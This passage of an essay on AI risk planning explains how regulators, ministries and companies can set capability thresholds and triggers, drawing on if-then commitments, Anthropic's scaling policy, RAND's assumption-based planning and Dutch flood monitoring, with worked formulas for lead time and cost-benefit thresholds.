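Slow adoption is much less reassuring to planners whose risks don't depend on it. A criminal group with a capable model can attack a hospital whether or not hospitals use AI. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly. The distinction between capability and power creates a need for thresholds, because people who want to withhold power from AI have to decide which abilities call for closer supervision and test for them before handing over control.

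The two sides agree more than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, but note that no definition of AGI would provide it, because AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who is far more worried about AI, also tries to avoid the term AGI. She would use different milestones for different purposes and describe in detail the consequence that makes each one worth forecasting. Her milestone of a self-sufficient AI population suits someone worried about extinction, but would be useless for setting school budgets.

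### Tying a named ability to a named action

An if-then commitment does this for safety. Holden Karnofsky gives the general form in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In the main example, X is the ability to guide a malicious amateur with a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, through making a weapon of mass destruction. The model has X if it gives the amateur, for instance, more than a 10% chance of success. Y is storage for the model that terrorists are very unlikely to break into, and safeguards that a determined user can't bypass.

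People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the ability next year gets protection then, while someone who doubts it will ever arrive expects to pay for little more than testing.

Nobody can run the real experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, from laboratory exercises with harmless materials to written quizzes. A quiz is much easier than the real task, so a model that fails one despite a serious effort to get its best performance is probably well short of the threshold, but passing proves little. Karnofsky suggests requiring the protections once tests indicate that the ability is near, which leaves a buffer.

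Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell when a risk threshold has been crossed. In May 2025 the company strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from amateurs was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, describes this "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

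The higher thresholds created a different problem. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to pause or slow down if a model crossed them before the company had certain protections, which Karnofsky thought could not be ready in time. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky is defending his own changes to the policy, but this admission is credible because it reflects badly on his employer.

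Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped the implied promise to pause even if other developers did not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other developers, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks, may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

A planner can reduce both problems by giving the verdict to someone who loses nothing by it and by splitting the response into two stages. Precautions that take little money or effort can begin when nobody can rule out the danger, and more demanding ones can begin when there is good evidence that the danger is real.

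### Signposts, triggers and warning time

Military planners faced similar uncertainty when the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, identify those that could fail during its lifetime, and choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. A signpost must be unambiguous and hard to fake.

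One example comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European limit of 35% on the Soviet Union's share of the market. Shell's planners worked out who might lead a Soviet opening to the West and watched for them. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as chief economic adviser in 1985. A company today could write down the assumption "AI won't handle our customers' complaints before 2030" and look for signs that it is wrong.

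Dewar and colleagues then work out when a planner can safely wait. If a warning is likely and would leave enough time to respond, the planner can wait for it. Waiting is also safe if no warning is likely but the response is quick enough to work after the assumption fails. In every other case, the planner should consider acting now. RAND still develops such methods under the name "decision making under deep uncertainty". *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) presents this approach as a way to use several models of the future and look for robust plans.

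Flood planners have added a way to find the last safe date for a decision. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) applies it to the Dutch programme for adapting to rising seas. The method starts from the point when existing defences will no longer be adequate and counts back the time needed to study, prepare and build the next ones. The trigger is the value of a signpost, or monitored indicator, at which planners act.

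Haasnoot and colleagues monitor both the cause of a problem and its effects. Sea level tends to give an earlier and cleaner signal than flood damage, which has many causes but is more convincing to the officials who have to act. In AI, time horizons are like sea level, and the share of AI's work that employers have to redo is more like flood damage.

They judge signposts on whether they are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution that can act. METR's time horizons are fairly measurable and timely, but no government has to act when they rise.

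### Counting back from the event

These methods give a procedure that works for AI:

1. Name the decision and the person who will take it.
2. Describe the event that the plan must be ready for, at a level somebody can measure.
3. Add up the preparation time, including the time to publish results and agree on a response, and count back from the event.
4. Choose an early indicator to start preparation and a confirming one for the expensive steps.
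5. Name the judge, and set a date to review the threshold even if no system has met it.

If the indicator doubles at a steady rate, the third step is

trigger level = level that matters ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If preparation takes 18 months and the indicator doubles every six, the indicator will double three times before preparation is complete. The trigger must therefore be set at one-eighth of the level that matters. An agency preparing for AI that can complete 160-hour tasks has to start when AI can complete 20-hour tasks. If testers need three months to publish a result and ministers take another three to respond, the total delay is 24 months, and the trigger falls to one-sixteenth of the level that matters, or 10 hours.

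The doubling time makes an enormous difference. Here are the triggers for a planner who needs 18 months to get ready for AI that completes month-long (167-hour) software tasks half the time, using METR's estimates for three different periods:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.8 | 24 hours |
| 131 days | 4.2 | 9 hours |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 2.3 hours |

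AI passed the nine-hour mark in February 2026. Even on the slowest trend, the record would have reached 24 hours around August, so this planner should already have started. METR could not have confirmed the 24-hour mark because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a trigger has to lie well within the range the test can measure.

### How likely the event has to be

Lead time shows when preparation would have to start, but not whether it is worth the money. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Preparing now saves p × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

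p > C ÷ L

If preparation costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the planner should prepare once the probability exceeds 5%. If preparation would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. The rule assumes that the planner can't wait for better information and still be ready in time.

If L is large enough, the rule seems to justify almost any precaution, which is the reasoning Sarma and colleagues warn against. Planners can partly correct for this by counting everything in C, including delayed products and research that never happens. They should also compare a precaution that has a high C with those that have a lower C and would prevent most of the same loss.

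Having two indicators lets a planner act in stages. Suppose a regulator thinks a dangerous ability has a 10% chance of arriving within two years. An early indicator appears 80% of the time when the ability is on its way and 20% of the time when it isn't, so seeing it raises the chance to 31%. A confirming indicator appears 70% of the time when the ability is on its way and 5% of the time when it isn't. If the two indicators' errors are independent, seeing both raises the chance to 86%. A regulator who would draft rules at 20% and enforce them at 50% would start drafting after the early indicator and enforce the rules only after the confirming one.

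### Three planners with different thresholds

A safety regulator might want secure storage and outside testing in force before any developer has a model that can carry out, with 80% success, cyberattacks that would take an expert 40 hours. If writing the rules and hiring inspectors takes 18 months, and the 80% time horizon for such attacks doubles every six months, the trigger is a horizon of five hours, three doublings short of 40. The regulator needs results for unreleased models, so the judge should be a public testing body with access to them. That body could confirm the danger by letting a model attack a realistic copy of a company's network.

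If preparing costs $200 million and would prevent a $20 billion loss, a 1% probability is enough to justify it, so the regulator can accept many false alarms. It should recalculate the trigger every quarter and ask developers how fast their research is moving, because if AI research sped up and the doubling time fell to three months, the trigger would drop from five hours to about 38 minutes.

A labour ministry has a different problem, because job losses may build up gradually. Karnofsky considers if-then commitments a poor fit for such harms, so it makes sense for benefits to rise with measured losses instead of starting at a single threshold. The ministry still needs 24 months to pass a law and build the payment system.

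The ministry's early indicator could be the share of AI's work in workplace trials that nobody has to redo. Suppose this share rises by a steady 1.5 percentage points a month, and the ministry expects heavy job losses when it reaches 80%. To act 24 months ahead, the ministry would set its trigger at 44%. If companies would need another year to reorganise before cutting jobs, it could wait until 62%. The statistics office would confirm the losses from its employment figures. If the system costs $2 billion and would prevent $8 billion of hardship, it is worth building when the probability of heavy job losses is above 25%, a much higher threshold than the regulator's.

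The third planner is a company about to sign a ten-year contract for customer support. After signing, it can do only what the contract allows, so it can't adjust its threshold later. It therefore needs a break clause and has to decide how much to pay for one. Suppose that at the start of each year there is a 5% chance that AI becomes cheaper than the supplier, if it hasn't already, and that it then stays cheaper. Suppose also that being locked in would cost the company $1 million for each year in which AI was cheaper. The expected loss over the ten years is about $2.4 million, so a clause that avoids it is worth buying at any price below that.

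The clause might apply when AI resolves 90% of a random sample of queries for half the contract price, including the pay of anyone who checks the answers. An auditor whom both sides chose before signing would have to confirm this in two consecutive quarters. This test is stricter than a regulator's trigger because, as Aguilera Briones argues, false positives are acceptable in a threshold that sets off protection but not in one that settles a dispute. The contract should also let either side renegotiate after five years, in case AI changes the work so much that the sample of queries no longer represents it.
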